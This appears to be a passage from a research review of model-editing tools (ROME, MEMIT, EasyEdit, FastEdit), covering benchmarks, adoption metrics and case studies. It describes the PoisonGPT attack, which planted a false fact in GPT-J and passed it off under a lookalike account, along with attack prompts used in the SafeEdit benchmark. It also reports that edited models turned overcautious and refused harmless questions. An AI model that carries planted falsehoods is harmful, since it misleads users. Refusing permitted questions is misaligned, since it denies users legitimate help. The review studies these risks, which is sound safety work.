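ROME and MEMIT need access to a model's weights, so EasyEdit can't apply them to models that companies offer only through an online service. On 31 August 2023, EasyEdit's developers added an option for gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, that uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service. EasyEdit sends the new facts to OpenAI and gets back the name of a customised model instead of its weights. The user can't choose a layer or compute a key, so this is ordinary fine-tuning rather than a locate-and-edit method like ROME or MEMIT.

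Library versions were another obstacle. In the EasyEdit README, the developers tell users to install version 4.34.0 of HuggingFace's transformers library for Mistral and to update to 4.40.0 for ROME on Llama 3. They left out three older editing methods because of version conflicts, and they note that results may vary slightly with the library version and the graphics card. A researcher can create a separate environment for each experiment, but this is harder for an engineer whose product already depends on one version of transformers.

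Memory probably excluded the most people. The README gives these requirements under default settings, in gigabytes of graphics memory:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 31 | 27 | 10 |
| MEMIT | 33 | 31 | 11 |
| MEND | 46 | 37 | 13 |
| IKE | 52 | 38 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 60 | 55 | 7 |

The model itself takes up about 27 of ROME's 31 gigabytes, because it has nearly seven billion weights stored at four bytes each. Storing each weight in two bytes would halve that, but the developers say to turn this option off when reproducing their ROME results on KnowEdit, their benchmark. With the defaults, a 24-gigabyte consumer card is too small. Being able to edit on such a card was still a selling point years later, when *UltraEdit* (Gu et al., 2026) claimed to have the only method that could do so with a 7-billion-parameter model.

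Editing was also slower than the "around 5 seconds" given in the README. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Wang and colleagues measured 188 seconds for ten ROME edits and 169 seconds for ten MEMIT edits. MEND took about 6 seconds for ten edits, but only once it had been trained. ROME's time of about 19 seconds per edit is still quick, and few practitioners would have rejected it for that reason.

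### FastEdit, a simpler wrapper

FastEdit took a narrower approach, offering only ROME. Its developer, Yaowei Zheng, publishes as hiyouga and wrote 25 of its 26 commits, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. A Chinese-language introduction, *FastEdit简介*, lists GPT-J, Llama, Llama 2, BLOOM, Falcon, Baichuan and InternLM as supported models. Users could install FastEdit as a versioned package with one command and run it with another, specifying a file of edits, a model, a settings file and a prompt template.

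The example in hiyouga's *FastEdit* (2023) edits a copy of Ziya-13B, a chat model, with the settings for Llama-13B. This is closer to what a practitioner might want than a benchmark run on GPT-2 XL. The to-do list, which also seems aimed at practitioners, includes adding MEMIT for large numbers of facts, finding the subject and new answer in a text automatically, and editing instruction-following models without making them worse.

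No copy of the to-do list marks these items as done. Zheng created the FastEdit repository on 9 July 2023, three days before EasyEdit's first version, and last changed the code on 13 August, two days before the EasyEdit paper. The EasyEdit developers reused portions of FastEdit's code, but practitioners who had built on FastEdit were left with a package that nobody updated, much as with the original ROME code.

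### EasyEdit's results on Llama 2

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, using questions from zsRE. One of the methods, FT-L, comes from the ROME paper and fine-tunes a single layer while limiting how much its weights can change.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 56.9 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 57.0 |
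| SERAC | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 60.6 |

ROME and MEMIT do well in EasyEdit's original tests, but MEND and SERAC, which both need training first, score higher on both the original and the reworded prompts. IKE, which only changes the prompt, has the best portability, but it also changes many unrelated answers. GRACE almost never gives the new answer when the question is reworded, which makes its convenient rollback less attractive. All these scores may be too high, because the tests used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token instead of its own output.

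The portability column is hard to interpret. The April 2024 copy of the EasyEdit README has nearly the same table, but its portability scores are 10.46 for ROME, 6.03 for MEMIT and 0.13 for SERAC. In the paper's acknowledgments, Wang and colleagues thank a user for pointing out a problem with this metric on Llama-2-7B, which probably explains the change. Yet the paper still describes SERAC as completely failing to pass on the new knowledge, which fits 0.13 much better than the 57.8 in the paper's table. If SERAC does fail, ROME's almost identical 57.5 is no evidence of success. A score for the unedited model would help settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

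Wang and colleagues conclude that editing beats traditional fine-tuning in reliability and generalization. That conclusion depends on a single fine-tuning baseline, FT-L, which turned out to be a poor one. FT-L uses only the model's prediction at the last token to raise the probability of every token in the new answer at once, which is not how models are normally trained to produce long answers. On 1 March 2024, the developers added FT-M on a GitHub user's advice. FT-M trains the same layer on each token of the answer in turn.

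### KnowEdit and the stronger fine-tuning baseline

In January 2024 the group released KnowEdit, a benchmark that combines six existing datasets, together with the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The six datasets cover inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge:

- WikiData recent has 1,266 test facts that people added to the Wikidata database after July 2022.
- zsRE has 1,230 test questions in an extended version that also measures portability.
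- WikiBio has 1,392 tests that replace false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3.
- WikiData counterfact has 885 false statements about popular subjects.
- ConvSent has 800 tests that change the sentiment a model expresses about a topic.
- Sanitation has 80 tests that make a model answer "I don't know" to questions about private information, such as a home address.

On the fact datasets, an edit counts as a success only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. This is stricter than CounterFact's main scores, which only compare two probabilities. "Edit success" combines reliability and generalization. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-chat as announced on the project page in November 2024, after the developers fixed bugs that affected ROME and MEMIT.

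| Dataset | Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | ROME | 97.2 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| WikiData recent | MEMIT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 52.2 |
| WikiData recent | FT-M | 100.0 | 65.4 | 64.3 |
| zsRE | ROME | 96.8 | 52.6 | 53.7 |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 95.4 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| zsRE | FT-M | 100.0 | 60.3 | 89.8 |
| WikiData counterfact | ROME | 98.6 | 55.9 | 52.0 |
| WikiData counterfact | MEMIT | 98.1 | 58.6 | 46.6 |
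| WikiData counterfact | FT-M | 100.0 | 74.4 | 76.8 |

FT-M beats ROME and MEMIT in every column. It trains the layer that causal tracing selected for ROME, so the comparison with ROME mostly tests how the weights are changed, and plain training does better than ROME's formula. ROME's text was slightly more varied on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues themselves rate FT-M best overall. The toolkit's paper had presented editing as an improvement on fine-tuning, so this result is awkward, and the group deserves credit for publishing it.

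ROME's locality on zsRE also looks very different from the 99.6 in the EasyEdit paper. The models and code differ somewhat, but the choice of test questions probably matters most. The older test used unrelated questions from another dataset. Zhang and colleagues collected new questions, and their locality tests include other facts about the edited subject. ROME seems to preserve unrelated facts but change many answers about the subject itself. A user who corrects the name of a company's chief executive would presumably not want the model's answer about the company's headquarters to change.

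Editing worked badly for erasing information, although the README presents removing someone's phone number as a use of EasyEdit. On the Sanitation dataset, ROME made the model withhold 85% of the private answers, but only about half of the answers it was supposed to keep stayed the same. FT-M did slightly worse on both counts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods can't handle this task properly.

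They also looked at whether causal tracing finds a fact or only its subject. For the Japanese group SMAP, tracing pointed to roughly the same place, around layer 5, for its country of origin, that country's language and an unrelated fact about what kind of group it is. EasyEdit's default layers may therefore be reasonable places to change facts about a subject, but the choice of those layers is weak evidence that a particular fact is stored there.

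Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about side effects on the model as a whole. After five sequential edits, ROME and MEMIT left scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged. On TriviaQA, for example, ROME moved the score from 45.4 to 45.2. Five edits would be enough for a demonstration or a few urgent corrections. But when they made 1,000 sequential edits to facts from three datasets with ROME, FT-L or AdaLoRA (which trains small added matrices), every measure dropped sharply.

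## Usage counts: stars, forks, downloads and citations

Estimates of how far ROME, MEMIT and EasyEdit have spread depend on public counts, because nobody keeps a list of the people who edit language models. GitHub hosts all three repositories and shows how many users have starred (bookmarked) each one and how many have forked it (copied it to their own account). Package indexes count downloads and dependent projects, and literature indexes count citations. These numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because none of them shows whether anyone edited a model.

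### Stars and forks since 2022

The ROME figures below come from Ecosyste.ms and from an August 2026 copy of the repository page, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*. The MEMIT figure comes from the *MEMIT* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects. For EasyEdit, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, the exact counts come from Ecosyste.ms, and the two rounded ones come from srclog, another tracking site, and from beam's profile *zjunlp/EasyEdit*, which dates from May 2026 at the latest. The last column shows the average number of stars gained per month since the previous count or since the repository's creation.

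| Repository | Date | Stars | Forks | New stars a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 30 October 2024 | 569 | 120 | 569 ÷ 32.6 = 17 |
| ROME | August 2026 | 778 | – | 209 ÷ 21.5 = 10 |
| MEMIT | February 2026 | 541 | – | 541 ÷ (36 to 48) = 11 to 15 |
| EasyEdit | 16 July 2024 | 1,610 | 196 | 1,610 ÷ 14.2 = 113 |
| EasyEdit | 12 August 2025 | about 2,500 | 308 | 890 ÷ 12.9 = 69 |
| EasyEdit | 26 February 2026 | 2,723 | 344 | 223 ÷ 6.5 = 34 |
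| EasyEdit | by May 2026 | about 2,900 | 377 | at least 127 ÷ 3.1 = 41 |

MEMIT's rate is a range because SourcePulse gives the repository's age only as three years. EasyEdit's last rate is a minimum because "2.9k" could mean as few as 2,850 stars.

The MEMIT count needs some caution because SourcePulse's description of MEMIT wrongly places the edits in the attention layers, and GitHub's own count is missing from the table. But SourcePulse's star counts seem sound. In February 2026 it showed 2,721 stars for the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, two fewer than Ecosyste.ms did. SourcePulse's *rome*, an undated page from between the two ROME counts, shows 653 stars, 27 of them from the previous 90 days. This is 9 a month, close to the table's 10.

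EasyEdit grew much faster than the two original repositories, especially at the start. Its growth then slowed to about a third of the early rate and may have picked up again in 2026. ROME slowed too, though people were still starring it more than two years after the last change to its code. SourcePulse also ranked EasyEdit in the top 17% of the projects it tracks, ROME in the top 52% and MEMIT in the top 59%, so the original repositories are about as popular as a typical project on the site.

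### What a star or a fork shows

A star takes one click and shows interest at most. ZJUNLP, the research group behind EasyEdit, also keeps a reading list of papers on knowledge editing. The list contains no software, yet it had about 1,200 stars in October 2025, more than ROME or MEMIT. Many of EasyEdit's stars could likewise come from people who wanted to remember the project or follow the field.

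A fork takes slightly more commitment than a star, because people usually fork code to change it. But students also fork repositories for coursework, and many forks never change. One copy of *MEMIT* in another user's account has no stars, forks or releases, and its owner last updated it more than a year before Ecosyste.ms recorded it. The owner may have used it for a serious project or abandoned it immediately.

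Forks reflect actual work more closely than stars do, and EasyEdit's lead is smaller on this measure. In its first 14 months EasyEdit gained about 14 forks a month (196 ÷ 14.2), compared with 3.7 for ROME up to October 2024 (120 ÷ 32.6). EasyEdit's rate was therefore just under four times ROME's for forks, compared with six and a half times for stars over the same periods. ROME had one fork for every five stars, EasyEdit one for every eight and the reading list one for every fifteen. ROME's higher ratio of forks to stars makes sense if people came to its repository mainly to build on the code, since adding a method requires modifying it. EasyEdit users often only need to change a settings file, so some had no reason to fork the repository.

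GitHub also counts watchers, who subscribe to notifications about a repository's activity. Someone whose product relied on a tool would have a reason to watch it. ROME went from 7 watchers in October 2024 to 8 in August 2026, while gaining 209 stars. EasyEdit went from 22 watchers in July 2024 to 25 in February 2026, while gaining 1,113 stars. These small numbers don't rule out serious users, since engineers can follow a project in other ways, but they give no sign of a growing group of people who depend on the code.

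The best sign of hands-on use is probably the number of people who open issues, since most of them have presumably tried to run the code. Ecosyste.ms lists 439 issues on EasyEdit from 211 authors, 66 of whom were active in the latest year recorded. The maintainers labelled 291 issues as questions and only 17 as bugs. Fifteen people opened 139 of the issues, about a third, so a few users apparently worked with the toolkit for some time. The author count includes some insiders, since at least one person who often opened issues also contributed code, but it misses users who had nothing to report because their edits worked the first time. A reasonable guess is that EasyEdit has had at least a couple of hundred real users, though account names don't show how many of them work outside research.

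### Downloads and dependent projects

Download counts are less informative because few people install these tools as packages. The EasyEdit repository has two packages on PyPI, the standard index for Python software. Ecosyste.ms recorded 18 downloads of easyedit2 and 14 of easysteer in one month of early 2026. Services that automatically copy every package on PyPI could have made all 32 downloads.

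The PyPI count of 32 for that month does not measure how many people used EasyEdit. Each package exists only in a single development version and is described as a framework for steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs without changing its weights. Someone who wanted to run ROME had little reason to choose either. The 2024 README, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, gives instructions for copying the whole repository from GitHub or downloading a Docker image, and neither adds to the PyPI count.

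EasyEdit had no tagged releases to count either, according to its July 2024 record at Ecosyste.ms, although its README displays the version number 0.0.1. Downloads of the KnowEdit benchmark would be a poor substitute, because people need a benchmark only if they are testing editing methods, so a high number would mostly be evidence of research.

Dependencies are harder to produce by accident, since a developer has to decide that their own software needs the tool. Ecosyste.ms lists no packages or repositories that depend on easyedit2 or easysteer. By contrast, EasyEdit itself requires PEFT, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning a model by training only a small number of weights, so people who install EasyEdit's requirements also download PEFT. Widely used libraries often spread this way, as parts of other tools, but EasyEdit's packages had not begun to do so by early 2026.

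However, the dependents count would not include a company that copied EasyEdit's code into a private project or a researcher who copied it into a folder next to their own scripts. The count of zero makes it unlikely that other public tools were building on the packages, but it is weak evidence about private use.

### Citations

Citations mainly measure attention from researchers. A May 2025 copy of an index at the Technical University of Munich lists 584 citations for the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, while an undated entry in another index, Awesome LLM Papers, lists 165. Because the counts differ so much between indexes, it only makes sense to compare papers within the same one. Awesome LLM Papers lists 50 citations for the MEMIT paper, also by Meng and colleagues, which is less than a third of its count for ROME.

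ROME leads MEMIT by much less in stars (778 to 541) than in citations, and part of the lead in stars exists because ROME's stars were counted later. The lead in stars is probably smaller partly because many researchers cite ROME for causal tracing or for its claims about where a model stores facts, and don't plan to edit anything. MEMIT is more narrowly about editing, so its readers may be more interested in the code.

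Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues tenth in its March 2026 list of the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. But its code repository has only a middling rank on SourcePulse, so ROME's ideas have spread further than its code. Toolkits may have contributed to this gap, since a researcher who runs ROME through EasyEdit would normally cite the ROME paper too. Citation counts can't separate these researchers from those who used the original code or from those who used neither.

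### Did bundling bring in new users?

EasyEdit has about three and a half times as many stars as ROME, but it also had better timing. ROME's repository was already nine months old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made language models a popular subject. EasyEdit's repository appeared about five months after ChatGPT, so all of its early growth took place during the boom, which surely explains part of its 113 stars a month. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that more people started editing models because one library offered many methods.

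Timing explains the later growth less well. From July 2024 to February 2026, EasyEdit gained 58 stars a month (1,113 ÷ 19.3). ROME gained about 10 a month over a largely overlapping period, when both repositories were publicly available. EasyEdit's early stars may have made it easier to find, but the sixfold difference probably also reflects something about the toolkit. Both rates were down by nearly half from their earlier levels, although interest in language models was hardly fading, so general interest in the models seems to be a poor guide to interest in editing them.

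Even if EasyEdit itself attracted people, bundling several methods may not have been the reason. FastEdit offers only ROME, yet SourcePulse's page on EasyEdit lists FastEdit with about 1,000 stars, more than the original ROME repository has. FastEdit has averaged over 30 new stars a month since July 2023, roughly twice ROME's long-run average. Good timing, support for newer models and simple installation were apparently enough to attract those stars, and they could also explain much of EasyEdit's lead. EasyEdit also benefited from steady maintenance, conference tutorials and related projects on images and safety, all of which could attract stars from people with no interest in ROME or MEMIT.

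Judging by stars, people didn't abandon the original code for EasyEdit. If EasyEdit had mostly drawn its users from the originals, ROME should have lost about as much interest as EasyEdit gained. ROME's rate fell by about 8 stars a month, a seventh of EasyEdit's 58, and some of that fall would be normal for an ageing repository. MEMIT was still gaining stars in February 2026, with 6 in 30 days compared with 27 for EasyEdit. Stars are an imperfect measure of switching, though, because one person can star all three repositories.

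Some researchers didn't need a toolkit. The MEMIT-CSK paper, which Ecosyste.ms lists with its code, appeared in May 2023, two months before EasyEdit's first version. The EMMET team still worked from the original code in 2024, although EasyEdit was available. EasyEdit's developers added EMMET to the toolkit in July 2024, according to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Methods moved from the original code into EasyEdit, and some of the toolkit's users presumably came with them.

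EasyEdit may also have reached people outside this circle. Ecosyste.ms records the headings that curated software lists put each project under. ROME appears under "LLM Interpretability Tools", among others, while EasyEdit appears under headings for software libraries, the security of online AI services, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The people who compile these lists don't necessarily run everything they include, so this is better evidence of a wider audience than of wider use.

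Star counts don't show whether a toolkit attracted new kinds of users or only made editing easier for people who would have done it anyway. A doctoral student who would otherwise have spent a week adapting ROME to Llama adds one star to EasyEdit, and so does an engineer who would never have tried editing without it.

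## Case reports: who has used editing toolkits, and for what

People who write a paper or blog post usually explain what they wanted an edited model for, which a repository's stars can't show. The best-documented cases are spread unevenly across the three levels of use, and most are research on editing itself, even when they concern medicine or software. The clearest case of editing used as a tool is a security company's demonstration of an attack, which probably used the original ROME code rather than a toolkit. None of these cases involves an edited model in a commercial product.

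### Models that write code

Models that write code eventually recommend functions that no longer work, because software libraries keep changing. In *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) at China's National University of Defense Technology tested whether editing could correct such models without retraining them. ICSE 2025, a large software engineering conference, accepted the study. Their benchmark, CLMEEval, builds on EasyEdit, according to a copy of EasyEdit's README on GitLink.

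The team that brought editing to this new field already knew the subject. Several members had developed PMET, the variant of MEMIT, and Ecosyste.ms lists three pull requests (proposed code changes) to EasyEdit from the GitHub account that hosts CLMEEval.

CLMEEval has two tasks. In the first, the model writes Python code from an English description, with 21,055 edits from Stack Overflow. In the second, it writes a comment summarising a Python function, with 16,020 edits from code on GitHub. Each edit changes the model so that it produces the human-written answer to one input.

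To test generalization, Li and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V2, reword the descriptions. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that 95 kept their meaning. For functions, they renamed the variables, which changes the text but not what the code does. To test locality, they checked whether the model's outputs stayed the same for the five most similar inputs outside the set of edits. The locality test is deliberately hard, like CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects.

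The team ran six editing methods on three models. The table shows the percentage of CodeLlama-7B outputs that exactly match the expected text. A-GRACE is the team's extension of GRACE.

| Task | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | No edit | 0.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Write code | Fine-tuning one layer | 4.8 | 0.5 | 68.6 |
| Write code | ROME | 48.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
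| Write code | MEMIT | 8.2 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Write code | GRACE | 93.7 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| Write code | A-GRACE | 93.6 | 64.5 | 37.5 |
| Summarise code | No edit | 5.3 | 9.2 | 94.0 |
| Summarise code | Fine-tuning one layer | 53.6 | 50.4 | 36.3 |
| Summarise code | ROME | 73.9 | 73.9 | 0.0 |
| Summarise code | MEMIT | 37.3 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| Summarise code | GRACE | 99.6 | 11.5 | 91.9 |
| Summarise code | A-GRACE | 99.7 | 97.1 | 91.2 |

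ROME's locality was surprisingly poor. Exact match is a harsh measure, since one changed character counts as a failure, but BLEU, which measures partial overlap between two texts, gave a similar result. When CodeLlama wrote code for similar descriptions, its BLEU score against its earlier output fell from 99.3 to 2.0. A programmer who used ROME to correct one snippet would have got different code for nearly every similar request.

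ROME derives its key from a request's subject, and a request for code often has no obvious subject. Similar requests may also produce similar keys, so an edit to one would affect the others. The choice of layers could be another factor. Li and colleagues edited layer 5 with ROME and layers 4 to 8 with MEMIT in all three models, because earlier work had chosen those layers for Llama-2-7B. CodeLlama is based on Llama 2, but CodeQwen1.5 isn't, and ROME's reliability on the code-writing task was only 3.4% with that model. However, ROME reached 41.9% on StableCode with the same layer, so the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation.

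By contrast, GRACE learns nearly every edit and leaves other outputs alone, but it almost never applies an edit when the description is reworded. GRACE compares inputs by the hidden state of their last token, and Li and colleagues found that this often placed a reworded description no closer to the original than a different request. A-GRACE averages the hidden states of all tokens and passes the result through a small network, which they trained to place rewordings close together and other requests further apart.

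Li and colleagues conclude that A-GRACE greatly improves generalization without significantly affecting anything else. That is true for summaries, but for code, locality fell from 92.9% to 37.5%. They also report an average generalization of 76.6% on the code-writing task, but this is the average over both tasks, and code writing alone averages 61.2%. Even that figure may be a little high, because they picked the version of the small network that did best on the test set.

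The team in this study compared methods for editing code knowledge and then built a better one. They were researching editing itself and didn't want an edited model for writing software. Two later papers are closer to a practical need, though they are still studies of how to edit. *Don’t Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* deals with models that recommend functions that future versions of a library will drop. In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) look for alternatives to existing methods that change MLP weights.

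### Medical knowledge

Medicine seems like a natural use for editing, since guidelines change and a wrong answer can do harm. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MedEditBench, from two sets of medical exam questions. They ran every method except AnyEdit through EasyEdit.

They kept only questions that the model got wrong on its own but could answer when given a reference text. For each, they added a question that applies the same knowledge to a new clinical scenario and an unrelated question that the model already got right. Accuracy before editing was therefore 0% on the first two kinds and 100% on the third. The table shows accuracy after single edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the questions from MedMCQA, one of the two exam sets. LoRA fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and AlphaEdit is a more recent locate-and-edit method for long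 series of edits.

| Method | Edited question | New scenario | Off-topic question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |

After a ROME edit, the model still got two thirds of the edited questions wrong, and it lost more than a third of the off-topic answers it used to know. Either result would be hard for a hospital to accept. On the other exam set, MedExQA, ROME did better on new scenarios (43.5%) than on the edited questions themselves (37.0%), which would be odd if the edit had taught the model anything. But the difference is probably only three questions, because this model's scores on that set are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the set had 46 questions.

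Chen and colleagues think that inserting a bare answer, such as "Cervical vertebrae", teaches the model a phrase without the reasoning behind it. They suggest having the model write an explanation from a reference text, then inserting that explanation instead. This improved results by up to 11.3% and works with any editing method.

ROME did much better in a University of Glasgow study, *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025). The study took facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and called a fact rare if its two terms appeared together in fewer than ten documents in PubMed, a corpus of biomedical papers. On rare facts, ROME scored 98.0% on reliability, 68.4% on generalization and 83.7% on locality. MEMIT scored 86.2%, 47.4% and 98.1% on the same measures. The study used EasyEdit for its fine-tuning baseline, so it is only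 partly a case of toolkit use.

The two studies tested edits with different kinds of questions, which probably explains why their results seem to disagree. The Glasgow questions follow templates such as "What is Diabetes treated by?", with one subject and one relation, which is the form ROME's developers had in mind. Chen and colleagues used exam questions, which are less regular, and removed every question that the model could already answer. ROME's success probably depends more on the form of the question than on whether it is about medicine.

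Yi and colleagues found that, even on simple questions, the biomedical model BioMedLM remained about 16% less accurate on rare facts than on common ones after ROME edits. They attribute much of this gap to facts with several right answers, which are especially common among rare knowledge. Hypertension, for instance, is linked to heart disease, stroke and kidney disease, but a ROME request can specify only one new answer.

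*MedMKEB* (2025) extended EasyEdit to medical models that read images as well as text. It compared fine-tuning with four other methods, including MEND, SERAC and IKE, but used neither ROME nor MEMIT. EasyEdit's spread into a field therefore doesn't prove that ROME or MEMIT spread with it.

### SafeEdit and DINM: making a model refuse

EasyEdit's developers have tried to change a model's behaviour rather than its facts. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted models to refuse harmful requests even when a user wraps them in an attack prompt, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. They had GPT-4 write 60 harmful questions for each of nine categories and combined these with 48 attack prompts. The resulting benchmark, SafeEdit, has 1,350 test cases and measures whether the model refuses the request used for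 the edit, as well as other questions and attacks.

ROME and MEMIT were no use here, because they need a named subject and a harmful request may have none. Wang and colleagues designed a new method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), which works from a single example:

1. It compares the model's hidden states for a safe and an unsafe reply, and picks the layer where they differ most.
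2. It trains the second MLP matrix in that layer for a few steps, so that the safe reply becomes more likely.
3. During this training, it penalises changes in the model's answer to an ordinary question.

DINM still locates a layer to edit but replaces ROME's formula with ordinary gradient training. It also adds a short instruction to the end of every user's query, and that instruction accounts for a good part of the result. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, averaged over SafeEdit's five tests.

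| Model | Unchanged | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.7 | 64.8 | 81.7 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 71.6 | 80.3 | 96.6 |

The instruction alone achieved about half of the total gain without changing any weights. The edit alone achieved more, and combining the two achieved the most.

The edited models also became too cautious. When Wang and colleagues asked where the International Criminal Court sits, the models usually apologised and declined to give an opinion. Mistral's score on a general quiz fell from 51.2 to 47.5, and its summaries got worse. In a separate comparison, two standard safety training methods reduced Mistral's quiz score to about 10 and 6, while DINM left it at 42.9. Such large drops suggest that the standard methods could have worked better with other settings, so the comparison may overstate DINM's advantage.

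This paper is again research on editing by the people who maintain the toolkit. The code is in EasyEdit, so others can use it. Two of the authors work at Ant Group and Microsoft Research Asia, but the paper describes experiments, not a model in use at either company.

### PoisonGPT: a false fact in a public model

In July 2023, the security company Mithril Security showed how someone could hide a falsehood in a shared model. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where many developers get their models, under an account name one letter short of that of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention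 the planted falsehood.

This case meets the test for use as a tool because any method that inserted the same falsehood would have served Huynh and Hardouin as well as ROME. They wanted to show that users cannot tell where a model comes from. They also had a commercial reason to make this point, because the company was building AICert, a tool for proving a model's origin, and they used the post to invite readers to join its waiting list.

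Huynh and Hardouin probably used ROME's original code. GPT-J is one of the two models it supports, and the example in their post uses the same request format as the README by Meng and colleagues. EasyEdit's first numbered version and FastEdit's repository both date from the same month as the post. The toolkits therefore contributed little, if anything, to the best-known practical use of ROME.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. They conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. That is surely right for benchmarks like ToxiGen, since a false claim about the Moon landing has no obvious connection to toxic language. ToxiGen could not have shown, for example, whether the edit also changed the model's answers about other astronauts. Their claim that the model remains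 accurate on everything else therefore goes further than this evidence. It also goes further than the ROME paper, which reports some damage to neighbouring facts.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security admitted what the model was. A spokesperson agreed that AI models need closer scrutiny, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* cites PoisonGPT as evidence that attackers can adapt methods like ROME. Red Hat sells software to businesses, so this is an example of industry interest in editing as a threat to defend against.

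### Easy access as a risk

Two people at a small company could do this with research code, so toolkits might put the same attack within reach of many more. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and names both EasyEdit and FastEdit. The paper points out that the libraries come with worked examples, so someone with little programming skill can edit a model by supplying a few facts. Editing also takes little compute, needs only one example per fact, and leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged, which makes an edit hard to notice.

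Youssef and colleagues then review research on editing models for harmful ends. Some researchers used ROME to add bias or misinformation, and others used it to weaken a model's safety training or to spread false claims among models that exchange messages. ROME and IKE appear most often in this work, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to the methods needing few resources. Like PoisonGPT, these are demonstrations by people who study attacks. They show that harmful edits are possible, but not how often people make them.

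Anyone can upload a changed model to a sharing site and claim that it summarises news better, and the site doesn't check whether the model was also changed in ways the uploader didn't state. Youssef and colleagues think the most vulnerable people are those who only read text from such a model, because they may not know that a model was involved.

The paper also answers three objections, one of which is that editing damages models so badly that attackers would gain nothing. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions of ROME avoid the worst failures and that other kinds of editing seem free of them. A simpler reply is that an attacker may need only one false fact, can choose which one, and can discard any edit that visibly breaks the model. A company that wants hundreds of reliable corrections has none of these advantages, so the weaknesses of ROME and MEMIT may deter honest users more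 than dishonest ones.

Another objection is that most people use models such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders cannot access. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with privacy concerns often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a company's own employee could edit its closed model. This seems right, although it limits the danger to a smaller group of direct users.

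The last objection is that unedited models already contain bias and errors, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues reply that many detection methods rely on broad patterns, which a single targeted edit may not produce, and PoisonGPT is evidence for this.

They are less convincing when they argue that the toolkits themselves make much difference. They say that fine-tuning, unlike editing, needs hundreds of examples or more and tends to damage other knowledge. But on KnowEdit, the benchmark from EasyEdit's developers, plain fine-tuning of one layer inserted single facts more reliably than ROME and with better locality. An attacker without EasyEdit could do much the same with ordinary training code. Removing the toolkits would then achieve little, and the lack of checks on shared models would remain a problem whatever method the attacker used.

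Most of their proposals concern those checks and the models themselves. They want sharing sites to verify that a model results from the training its uploader describes, and to reward uploaders who declare their edits. They also suggest training models so that an edit ruins them unless the editor holds a private key, though they admit this may be hard. Existing detectors can often recognise facts changed with a locate-and-edit method, but they have more trouble with facts changed by MALMEN, which, like MEND, trains a second network to make its edits.

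### Deployed products

PoisonGPT came closest to deployment, because Mithril Security put a chatbot running the ROME-edited model online for anyone to try. But the chatbot was a demonstration, and its one edit was meant to make it state a falsehood.

The studies of code, medicine and safety describe experiments with edited models, and none reports that a product contains edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models? (2024)* calls existing methods "impractical in the production environment", but that judgment comes from laboratory tests, not from a survey of companies.

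Academic papers are unlikely to reveal commercial use, because a firm could correct a few answers in a private copy of Llama and serve the model to its customers without ever mentioning it. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether any company has an edited model in service. If one does, the news would most likely appear in the company's own engineering posts or in EasyEdit's news log, where the developers promptly announced that a conference had accepted CLMEEval.

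## Controlled tests of whether an edited fact holds in use

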